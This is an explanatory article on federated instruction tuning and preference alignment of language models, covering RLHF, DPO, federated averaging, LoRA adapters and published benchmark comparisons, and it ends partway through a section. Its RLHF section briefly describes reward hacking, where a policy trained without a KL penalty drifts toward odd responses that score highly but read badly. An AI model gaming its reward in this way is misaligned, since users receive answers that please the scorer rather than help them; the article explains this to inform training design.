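# Federated instruction tuning and preference alignment of language models

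## How language models are tuned, and how federated learning trains them

Federated instruction tuning and federated preference alignment adapt a language model to what people ask of it while the training data stay with the people or institutions that hold them. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference alignment trains it on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Both are usually centralised, with a developer gathering all the examples in one place. In the federated form, a server sends the model to the data holders, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own examples and returns the result, and the server merges the results into a single global model.

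### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question, so a model with no further training may follow one question with a list of similar questions, as web pages often do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also lists invented facts and toxic text among the faults. Knowledge alone does not cure such faults, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should know about the misconception, but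 nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$. For each pair the training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of the response and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before it. The sum runs over the response only, so the model learns to produce answers and gets no credit for reproducing the instruction. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues describe, a team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, and the training set for this stage held roughly 13,000 prompts.

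Good demonstrations take time and often expertise to write, and they do not show the model which answers people would have rejected. Comparing two answers is often easier than writing one, so developers usually add a stage that trains the model on comparisons.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

The basic record in this stage is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that a person preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the person rejected. Annotators may also rank several responses at once, which yields six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

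To learn from these records, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap in reward into a probability. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

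The formula also uses one reward function for everybody. Suppose that 70% of people always prefer a short answer to a long one, and the other 30% always prefer the long one. The best fit gives the short answer a reward about 0.85 higher than the long one. The gap would be the same if each person were undecided and picked the short answer 70% of the time, so the fitted reward can't distinguish between these two cases. Some disagreement is normal even among trained annotators. Those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

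A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers often start from the instruction-tuned model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead of the other.

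Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this score to train the language model itself. In this context the language model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The aim is to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

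The first term rewards responses that score well. The second penalizes moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and equals zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

Without the penalty, training tends to push the policy toward odd responses that score highly but read badly, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. This happens because the reward model was trained only on the kind of responses that the reference model produces, and its scores are unreliable for others. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy trained on reward alone could end up producing a single high-scoring answer.

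Developers cannot differentiate this objective directly because generating text means picking discrete tokens. Instead, they sample responses, score them, and make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. InstructGPT's version of PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value function that estimates future reward. Running all four is demanding even for a data centre, and more so for a client with a single graphics card.

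### The shortcut of direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from a known fact about the RLHF objective: for any reward function $r$, the best possible policy has the closed form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

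The best policy scales the reference model's probability for each response up or down according to the reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every response the model could give, so the formula is of little direct use for generating text.

It becomes useful in reverse. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

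and the awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a preference probability that contains two language models and no reward model. One can therefore fit the policy straight to the preference pairs, with an ordinary classification loss. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint survives implicitly, through the presence of the reference model in the loss.

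Mathematically, DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data to determine the rewards. With limited preference pairs and imperfect training, the two methods can produce different models.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for mobile phones, with next-word prediction on the keyboard as one of the intended uses. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, remains the standard. It works in rounds:

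1. The server selects some of the clients and sends them the current global model $\theta^t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ starts from $\theta^t$ and takes a number of gradient steps on its own data, arriving at a local model $\theta_k^t$.
3. The client sends $\theta_k^t$ back to the server. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server averages the local models into the next global model, $\theta^{t+1} = \sum_k p_k\, \theta_k^t$, and a new round begins.

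The weight $p_k$ is usually the client's share of the examples held by the clients selected for that round. If a hospital with 9,000 examples and a clinic with 1,000 are the only two, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Over the whole population of clients, the procedure aims to minimise

$$F(\theta) = \sum_{k} p_k F_k(\theta),$$

where $F_k$ is the average loss on client $k$'s data. When the weights follow dataset size, $F$ equals the average loss over all examples pooled together, so the federation pursues the same goal as a developer who had collected everything. Equal weights would change that goal: each client would count the same, however few examples it held.

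A federated round works the same way whatever the loss measures. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a framework for federated training of language models, keeps the four steps and changes only the loss in step 2. It uses the instruction-tuning loss or, to learn from preferences, the DPO loss. A federation can train a reward model in the same way. "Federated RLHF" refers to all methods that learn from preferences held by clients, including those without a reinforcement-learning stage.

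### Client drift

If every client took part in every round and made one step on all of its data, FedAvg would reproduce ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data, but it would need many rounds. Sending models over a network is slow, and McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. Clients therefore take many local steps in each round so that the model improves more per transmission.

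The drawback of local training is client drift, which *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) analysed. When clients' data differ, each client's loss has a different minimum. The longer a client trains alone, the closer it gets to its own minimum, so the average of the local models moves toward the average of those minima, which is generally not the minimum of the combined loss.

A model with a single parameter $w$ makes the difference visible. Let client A have the loss $w^2$, lowest at 0, and client B the loss $9(w-10)^2$, lowest at 10, with equal weights. The combined loss is lowest at $w = 9$, because errors cost B much more than they cost A. Now let both clients train to completion in each round. A returns 0, B returns 10, and the server averages them to 5. The next round starts from 5 and ends at 5 again, so further rounds do not help. (Had the two losses been equally steep,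 the average would have been correct.)

Smaller or fewer local steps reduce drift but slow training. Karimireddy and colleagues propose SCAFFOLD, which keeps the local steps and corrects each one by an estimate of how the client's direction differs from the average across all clients. Each client has to store its estimate between rounds.

### Adapters and the cost of sending a model

Language models make the traffic problem worse, because even a model that is small by current standards has billions of parameters. The survey *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls full-model tuning impractical in federated settings because it requires too much communication and local training. Most systems therefore train an adapter instead.

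The usual kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of the pretrained model and adds a trainable correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times m},\; r \ll \min(d, m).$$

A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. With rank $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% of that number. The method is based on the hypothesis that the change a model needs to adapt to a task has a simple structure, which a product of small rank can capture. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

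Each client receives the frozen model once, and after that clients and the server exchange only the adapters. In one configuration that Ye and colleagues list, the base model has 6.7 billion parameters and each client sends 4.2 million adapter parameters per round, about 0.06% as many. At two bytes per parameter, the adapters take up about 8 megabytes and the full model 13.5 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, uploading the adapters takes about eight seconds, compared with almost four hours for the full model. Adapters also save memory during training, though each client must still store and run the frozen model.

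Low-rank adapters introduce a small error because the server normally averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, and the product of two averages differs from the average of the products. If one client returns $B = 1$ and $A = 1$ and another returns $B = -1$ and $A = -1$, both corrections are $BA = 1$. But the averaged matrices are both zero, so the correction disappears.

### A few institutions or millions of devices

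The clients in federated learning can be organisations such as hospitals or banks (the cross-silo setting) or phones and other personal devices (the cross-device setting). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical number of clients at 2 to 100 in the cross-silo setting and up to ten billion in the cross-device setting. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a cross-silo range of two to several hundred.

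The behaviour of the clients matters as much as their number. An organisation is almost always reachable, and the server can contact it individually and expect it back in the next round. A phone typically joins only when it is charging and on wi-fi. Avent and colleagues expect at least 5% of the devices in a round to drop out, and most devices to take part in a given training task only once. Institutions are therefore much better suited than phones to methods that need a client to store information between rounds, such as SCAFFOLD, and to methods that group clients by tracking each one over time.

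Most practical experience with federated learning comes from cross-device systems. The most prominent production systems are of this kind, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), and Google's mobile keyboard is a long-standing example. Tuning a language model with billions of parameters requires far more from a client's hardware than training a keyboard model does, and an institution with its own graphics cards can meet that requirement more easily than a phone can.

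### Why the data stay local

Instructions are sensitive because people include private details in them. Someone may ask a chatbot about a symptom or a quarrel with an employer, and a hospital's examples may describe its patients. Preferences add information that the prompt lacks. A person who consistently picks one of two answers about abortion, for example, has disclosed an opinion. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, argue that most users would refuse to share such records, and that training on them without explicit consent may breach privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR. The legal claim is too broad, since consent is only one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data, but a developer who wants to collect the records centrally does need one of those grounds.

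Keeping raw data on the client reduces exposure but does not guarantee privacy. The updates are computed from the data, and an observer can sometimes recover what a user typed from them. A guarantee requires an additional technique, such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can influence the result. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that deployed systems offer meaningful guarantees of this kind, but that verifying the server's part in them remains an open problem.

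### Two kinds of difference between clients

Data heterogeneity is any difference between clients' data, whether in topic, language, quality or amount. For example, a bank's examples may concern market news while a clinic's concern symptoms, and one model can learn both without contradiction. Preference disagreement is the narrower case in which clients rank the same responses to the same prompt differently. If one client prefers a two-line answer about treating a mild fever and another prefers a full page, any single ranking of the two answers contradicts one client's preference.

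## Supervised instruction tuning across clients

Clients that hold instructions paired with good answers can tune a shared model using only FedAvg and adapters, and most later methods build on this baseline. Researchers compare the result with local training, in which one client tunes the model on its own examples, and with centralised training, in which a developer pools all the clients' examples. A federation has to beat local training to be worth joining. The gap between federated and centralised training shows how much performance the clients lose by keeping their data separate.

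### What a client does in a round

Ye and colleagues tuned Llama 2, in the version with 7 billion parameters, over 200 rounds. A selected client works through these steps:

1. It puts each example into a prompt template, a fixed frame of text with one slot for the instruction and one for the response.
2. It marks the response tokens, because only these count toward the loss.
3. It loads the base model, frozen and compressed to 8 bits per parameter, and attaches the current adapters from the server.
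4. It makes 10 gradient steps on batches of 16 examples. These steps change only the adapters.
5. It uploads the adapters, and the server averages them, weighted by dataset size.

The template comes from Alpaca, an earlier instruction-tuned model from Stanford, and includes an instruction to write "a response that appropriately completes the request". All clients and anyone who later prompts the model should use the same template, because the adapters learn to answer in that context.

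Leaving the instruction out of the loss matters most when answers are short. In the financial data that Ye and colleagues used, an instruction averages 61 tokens and a response averages 3. A loss over the whole text would mostly train the model to predict financial news.

In the general-purpose experiment, 20 clients hold 20,000 examples in total, and two clients train in each of 200 rounds. On average, a client takes part in 20 rounds and passes over its data about three times. Each selected client takes 10 training steps per round however many examples it holds, so a client with more data has more influence only through its weight in the average. The learning rate depends on the round number, so clients training in the same round use the same rate even if they join rarely. Training fits on one consumer graphics card, and 100 rounds take one to two hours per client.

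### How much a client sends

Ye and colleagues report 4.2 million adapter parameters, which matches rank-8 adapters on two weight matrices in each of Llama 2's 32 layers (64 adapters with 65,536 parameters each). But they used rank 8 for preference training and rank 32 for most of their instruction tuning. If they adapted the same matrices in both cases, an instruction-tuning client uploaded four times as many parameters, 16.8 million, or 34 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is still only 0.25% of the base model.

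A client that takes part in 20 rounds would download and upload about 1.3 gigabytes of adapters in total, compared with 540 gigabytes if it exchanged the full model each time. The single download of the frozen base model is ten times as large as all the adapter traffic.

Low-rank adapters reduce upload size more for larger models, because a square matrix grows with the square of its width and an adapter grows only in proportion to the width. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) calculates that for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, rank-32 adapters on two matrices per layer take 528 megabytes per upload, or about 0.07% of the full model.

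Some methods reduce the amount of data sent during training. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) introduces one that sends half as much as ordinary adapter averaging. On eight clients that each held a different language task, it had the highest average score of the methods compared. Other ways of sending less data lower accuracy. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with IA3, which trains only a few vectors that scale the model's internal signals. With five clients and Qwen3-8B, LoRA sent a total of 1.51 gigabytes per round in both directions and IA3 sent 0.018, but the federated model's accuracy on the four tests was between 5 and 8 percentage points lower with IA3.

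Memory is a separate constraint, and using a smaller adapter saves little of it because the frozen model takes up most of the space. In the same experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 28.7 gigabytes of graphics memory with LoRA and 28.5 with IA3. With QLoRA, which stores the frozen model at lower precision, it needed under 21.

### FedIT, the first experiment

Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues made the first attempt at federated instruction tuning in *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (2023). They called the approach FedIT and released the code as Shepherd. Their data came from Dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 instruction-response pairs written by employees of the software company Databricks. The examples fall into eight categories, such as brainstorming, classification and question answering, and the researchers split them unevenly across 100 simulated clients.

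Zhang and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B and ran 20 rounds. In each round, five randomly chosen clients trained rank-8 adapters for one pass over their own examples. The adapters covered all linear layers, so they had 17.9 million parameters, four times as many as in the rank-8 configuration of Ye and colleagues. The resulting model, Shepherd-7B, then answered 20 questions from categories absent from its training data. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of one other model at a time, rating each answer from 1 to 10. The scores are totals over the 20 questions, so the maximum is 200.

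| Compared model | Its score | Shepherd-7B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training on all of Dolly-15k | 142.2 | 130.7 |
| LLaMA-7B without instruction tuning | 114.0 | 131.7 |
| One client, brainstorming | 120.0 | 131.0 |
| One client, closed question answering | 116.1 | 129.0 |
| One client, classification and brainstorming | 121.3 | 131.8 |

Twenty questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. The centralised model led by less than 0.6 points per question, and a few unusual questions could produce or remove that lead. GPT-4 rated every pair three times, which evens out its inconsistency but does not add questions or remove any consistent bias. When asked what would have happened if Isaac Newton had chosen biology, both models began with two identical sentences, and the centralised model then added two more. A judge biased towards longer answers would prefer the centralised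 model's answer even if the extra sentences were worth little. Shepherd-7B's score also varied between 129.0 and 131.8 depending on its opponent, although its answers could have stayed the same.

The comparison with single clients has a different weakness, because the local models had barely trained. An average client held about 150 examples, so one pass at a batch size of 32 took about five gradient steps, whereas the federation drew on 100 such passes. More local training might have narrowed the gap or, with so few examples, led to overfitting, and we can't tell which from the scores.

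Random selection also put the federation at a disadvantage against centralised training. With five of 100 clients drawn in each round, a given client has a $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, chance of never taking part in 20 rounds. Centralised training used every example once. The federated run involved about the same amount of training, but it probably used some clients' data several times and never used the data of about a third of the clients. Some of the difference in score may come from this gap in coverage rather than from averaging.

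### Seven algorithms against local training

Ye and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, testing FedAvg and six variants on general, financial, medical and programming data. FedProx penalises a client for moving its adapters far from the global ones, and SCAFFOLD corrects for client drift. The other four (FedAvgM, FedAdagrad, FedYogi and FedAdam) change how the server applies the combined update, for example by carrying over momentum from earlier rounds.

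| Data and clients per round | Test | Local | FedAvg | Best federated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2 of 20 | MT-Bench average (out of 10) | 2.844 | 3.346 | 3.488 (SCAFFOLD) |
| General, 2 of 20 | MMLU (%) | 38.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 (FedYogi) |
| Financial, 5 of 50 | Mean of four sentiment tests (%) | 69.9 | 79.1 | 80.7 (SCAFFOLD) |
| Medical, 2 of 20 | Mean of nine tests (%) | 39.8 | 44.6 | 44.6 (three tied) |
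| Code, 2 of 10 | MBPP (%) | 16.8 | 23.1 | 24.4 (FedAdagrad) |

MT-Bench consists of conversations with two questions each, and a language model grades the answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MBPP consists of short Python problems.

FedAvg and the six variants all beat local training on every row. The MT-Bench gain came mainly from the first question of each conversation, where the score rose from 3.85 to 4.65. On the follow-up question it rose only from 1.84 to 2.03. Each of the clients' examples is a single instruction with a single answer, so the examples contain little that would teach a model to handle a follow-up.

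The abstract's claim that all federated algorithms outperform local training holds for the averages but not for every test. FedAdam scored 51.3% on the medical test PubMedQA, compared with 56.3% for local training, and FedYogi scored below local training on one coding test. On BBH, a reasoning test in the general experiment, local and federated models scored almost the same.

No algorithm was best in every domain. FedAdagrad had the best score on six of the eleven coding measures, and SCAFFOLD had the best average on the financial tests. FedAdam came first on four of the nine medical tests, but its medical average was lower than FedAvg's. In finance, FedAdam and FedYogi scored more than three points below FedAvg, the simplest method, so a federation that chose either one for its results on another benchmark would have done better with FedAvg.

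These experiments are also a weak test of drift corrections. Ye and colleagues divided each dataset among the clients at random, so the clients held similar data and their models were unlikely to drift far apart. Many of the small differences between algorithms may therefore be noise or the effect of hyperparameters. The study's mixed-domain test, which gave each client a different subject, covered only FedAvg.

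### Beating GPT-4 at sentiment classification

Ye and colleagues claim that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, tuned with any of the federated algorithms, beats GPT-4 "by a significant margin" on a financial benchmark. The benchmark tests classification of financial text as positive, negative or neutral. The tuned models had been trained on 10,000 labelled examples of this task, while GPT-4 served as an untuned reference.

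| Test | GPT-4 | Local | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPB (news sentences) | 83.4% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| FiQA-SA (headlines and short posts) | 54.5% | 65.5% | 80.0% |
| TFNS (tweets) | 81.3% | 74.2% | 84.6% |

More than 80% of FedAvg's average lead comes from FiQA-SA, where even a client trained alone on about 200 examples beat GPT-4 by 11 points. A likely reason is the way the texts are labelled. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that annotators scored each text between −1 and 1, and that researchers later convert the scores into three classes. In their own version, "neutral" covers only scores from −0.05 to 0.05. A model can learn such cutoffs from labelled examples, but GPT-4 had to guess them. If Ye and colleagues converted the scores in a similar way, much of the lead comes from having learned a labelling convention.

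FedAvg beats GPT-4 by 1.7 points on FPB and 3.3 on TFNS, but FedYogi and FedAdam score below GPT-4 on both. The claim about "any" federated algorithm is therefore true only of the average over the three tests. The result shows that institutions can jointly train a small specialist classifier that matches a large general model from 2023. The tests don't measure general ability or how well the model answers open-ended questions about finance.

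### Why a local baseline is not enough

Ye and colleagues include no centralised model in any of their experiments. A federated model learns from many times more examples than a local one, so it should win even if averaging wastes much of what the clients have learned. To find out how much it wastes, one needs the score of the pooled model as well:

$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \frac{s_{\text{federated}} - s_{\text{local}}}{s_{\text{centralised}} - s_{\text{local}}}.$$

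FedAvg raised the MT-Bench average by 0.5 points, but its share of the possible gain cannot be determined from the published results. The share would be about 90% if centralised training reached 3.4, but only 30% if it reached 4.5. The clients could stop looking for better algorithms if the share were 90%, whereas a share of 30% would be a strong reason to keep looking or to seek a lawful way to pool the data.

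For Shepherd-7B, the share is about half, using the average of the three local models. This is only a rough guide because GPT-4 scored the models in separate pairings.

### The gap on newer models

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, who work with the company Sherpa.ai and used its federated-learning platform, trained nine base models in all three ways. Five clients shared each dataset, and all of them took part in each of four rounds. Local and centralised models trained for the same number of passes over their data. Two of the four tests are the sentiment sets FPB and FiQA-SA, and the other two, MedQA and MedMCQA, consist of multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. With LoRA adapters, two of the models had these accuracies:

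| Test | Qwen3-8B: local | Federated | Centralised | Llama 3.1 8B: local | Federated | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 55.4% | 68.3% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| MedMCQA | 54.7% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 54.7% | 71.0% | 68.7% |
| FPB | 69.1% | 86.3% | 87.2% | 61.2% | 84.6% | 86.6% |
| FiQA-SA | 65.0% | 90.2% | 91.5% | 77.1% | 91.0% | 89.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, federated training achieved between 86% and 95% of the possible gain. With LoRA, federated training scored on average about 16 points above local training and 1.2 points below centralised training across all 32 combinations of model and test.

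The federated model beat the centralised one in eight of the 32 cases, by up to 4.3 points, and fell 12 points behind in one case. Each configuration ran with a single random seed, so differences of one or two points might not recur if the runs were repeated.

The local baseline is also weaker than it would be in a real hospital. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues made the clients differ by giving them different proportions of each label. On the medical questions, the label is the letter of the correct option, so one client's correct answers might fall on B unusually often. A model trained only on that client's data can learn to favour B, and averaging over five clients cancels much of this bias. Real hospitals differ in their patients and specialties rather than in the positions of correct answers, so the lead over local training probably overstates what they would gain from federated training.

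All four tests also have a closed set of answers, and the model is trained to produce one letter. Writing a helpful reply of several paragraphs is harder to learn, and here the evidence is less favourable to plain averaging. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* compares centralised training with FedIT on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output. After tuning on Dolly-15k or Alpaca, the FedIT models scored 2.8 to 6.3 points lower than the centralised ones. On MT-Bench, after tuning on chat data, the two were close, and FedIT was slightly ahead in two of six cases. However, the base models (TinyLlama, LLaMA and LLaMA 2) were all older than those in the Sherpa.ai benchmark. The task, the model or both could therefore explain why the gap was small on Qwen3 with closed answers and larger on LLaMA 2 with open answers.

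Part of the IFEval gap may come from the error of averaging the two adapter matrices separately. A method called FLoRA avoids it. As Guo and colleagues explain, it stacks the clients' matrices instead of averaging them. For two clients,

$$\begin{bmatrix} B_1 & B_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \end{bmatrix} = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2,$$

so the server obtains the exact sum of their corrections, and it can build the averaging weights into the matrices. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, FLoRA stayed within about one point of centralised training in all six IFEval comparisons. It was expensive, since the stack grows with the number of clients: on LLaMA 2 with Dolly-15k, it moved 17.3 gigabytes in total, compared with FedIT's 2.6. Stacking also allows a correction of higher rank than averaging does, which could improve the score by itself.

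*Beyond Parameter Aggregation* proposes FedCoFiT, which reduces communication by having clients exchange text. Each client tunes its own model and answers a set of public prompts. For every prompt, the server groups answers of similar meaning, picks a typical one from the largest group and returns it to all clients as a training example. On LLaMA with Dolly-15k, FedCoFiT used 6 megabytes of traffic in total and scored 54.4 on IFEval, compared with 50.4 for FedIT and 54.2 for centralised training. The 500 public prompts came from the same dataset as the clients' own examples, and a real federation might not find public prompts that match its private data so well. The method also produces one model per client instead of a global model.

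The centralised models in these two comparisons are also trained with adapters. According to Guo and colleagues, adapters usually come close to full-model tuning, but full tuning tends to do better. An organisation that could pool its data and tune every parameter might therefore gain more than the measured gap.

### Smaller models and the choice of test

Federated tuning is harder on phones. In *EdgeFlowerTune*, Geng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran it on Android phones and small computing boards with 6 to 16 gigabytes of memory. They consider models with several billion parameters infeasible on typical devices of this kind and used models with 1 billion or fewer. They left out iPhones because iOS shuts down background programs that use a lot of memory.

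On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 63.2% before tuning, 72.0% after local training, 77.7% after FedAvg and 80.2% after centralised training. FedAvg closed about 70% of the gap between local and centralised training. This is a smaller share than for Qwen3-8B in the Sherpa.ai benchmark, but the tasks and numbers of rounds differ too much to attribute the difference to model size.

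These models trained on the task that the test measures. General instruction tuning can instead lower scores on the same test. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026), federated tuning on 3,000 Alpaca examples lowered the BoolQ score of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by 6.4 to 7.4 points, even though the loss on unseen Alpaca examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.33 and 1.36. The BoolQ score of LLaMA 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, held steady or improved. A larger model may have more room to learn the new format without losing other abilities, but two models and one dataset cannot establish this. A federation that tunes small models needs to test both the instructions its clients care about and the abilities that the base model already had.

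## Clients with different tasks and data of uneven quality

Real clients differ more than simulated clients made by splitting a single dataset at random. A bank and a software company have few instructions in common. One client may hold a hundred examples and another a hundred thousand, and some of the answers are poor. Training on varied tasks can make the global model more capable overall but worse at the task a particular client cares about.

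### Broad ability and specialist skill

In the FedIT paper, Zhang and colleagues call varied instructions a "blessing" because a client's own examples may lack whole categories, such as creative writing or factual questions, and the other clients fill these gaps. Their experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of variety, because the federated model learned from more examples as well as more categories. A direct test would compare two federations with equal amounts of data, one with mixed clients and one with similar clients. The paper also extends the argument to clients who write in different languages, but the dataset it uses, Dolly-15k, is in English.

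Ye and colleagues ran a small mixed-domain test with four clients holding general instructions, mathematics, code and financial sentiment data. Each client had 5,000 examples, so FedAvg weighted them equally. The general test uses the first question of each MT-Bench conversation. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and F1 combines precision and recall.

| Model | General (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Finance (FPB, F1) |
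|---|---|---|---|---|
| General client alone | 4.288 | 0.061 | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| Mathematics client alone | 4.213 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.420 |
| Code client alone | 4.100 | 0.052 | 0.165 | 0.511 |
| Finance client alone | 2.213 | 0.055 | 0.122 | 0.834 |
| FedAvg over all four | 4.600 | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.805 |

FedAvg had the best average rank over the four tests. (The published figure is 1.4, but its ranks of 1, 2, 2 and 2 average 1.75. The other averages contain the same error, so the order of the models does not change.) FedAvg beat the specialist only on general questions. The mathematics and code clients scored almost as well on those questions as the general client, so their examples probably teach much of the same skill, and the federation could combine what they had learned.

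The specialists won on the other three tests. The federated model scored about 3 F1 points lower than the finance specialist and more than a quarter lower than the mathematics specialist. The coding specialist solved 27 of 164 problems and the federated model solved 22, a difference that could be chance. Without a centralised model for comparison, we can't tell whether averaging caused these losses or a single adapter would have struggled with the four subjects anyway.

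The finance client does better training alone if it only needs to classify news. If it also wants a model that can answer ordinary questions, its own model is a poor choice, scoring 2.2 out of 10 compared with 4.6 for the federation's model.

### Adding clients from another field

A specialist federation that is short of data might invite clients from outside its field. In *DoFIT*, Xu, Shu and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding 20 clients holding general instruction data to a federation of 50 finance clients. Under plain averaging, the mean F1 on four financial tests fell from 0.784 to 0.770. The score on news sentences fell by more than 4 points, while the score on tweets rose by more than 3.

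Their remedy, DoFIT, limits what the fields share. Each field has its own server, which averages its clients' adapters as usual and then ranks the adapter matrices by size, assuming that larger ones affect the model more. It sends only the top-ranked matrices to a second server, which averages those submitted by both fields. Each field then adds a small adjustment based on the shared version to its own matrices, because overwriting them could erase what its clients had taught the model, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This produces one model per field instead of a global model.

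DoFIT reached an F1 of 0.804 on finance. It used adapters on a different part of the network from the baseline above. With those same adapters, finance clients alone scored 0.788, so DoFIT's gain was 1.6 points. In medicine, mean accuracy rose from 19.2% with medical clients alone to 25.8% with DoFIT. On MedMCQA, one of the two medical tests, DoFIT scored 25.5%, while random guessing would score 25%. The improvement may therefore only reflect the model answering in the expected format more often.

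### Covering one field

Clients in the same field can also differ. For example, one clinic may see mostly heart patients and another mostly children. *Optimizing Cross-Client Domain Coverage for Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) divided medical, financial or mathematical examples among 10 or 100 clients, varying how uneven the split was. More uneven splits did not consistently raise or lower the scores. This result is compatible with the losses in the four-client test, because the clients in that test worked in different fields.

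Wang and colleagues argue that the clients' combined coverage of the field matters more. To measure it, they turn each example into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Let $S$ be a reference set of examples from the field and $T$ the examples from that field held by all the clients together. Cross-client domain coverage is

$$d(S,T) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\, \max_{t \in T}\, \mathrm{sim}(s,t),$$

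where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. In words, one finds the closest training example to each reference example and averages these similarities. Suppose the reference set has one question each on heart disease, diabetes and skin conditions, and the closest training examples have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Coverage is then 0.7. A hundred further copies of the heart question would leave it there, whereas one good question about skin conditions, with a similarity of 0.9, would raise it to 0.9.

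Their method, FedDCA, raises coverage by adding public examples:

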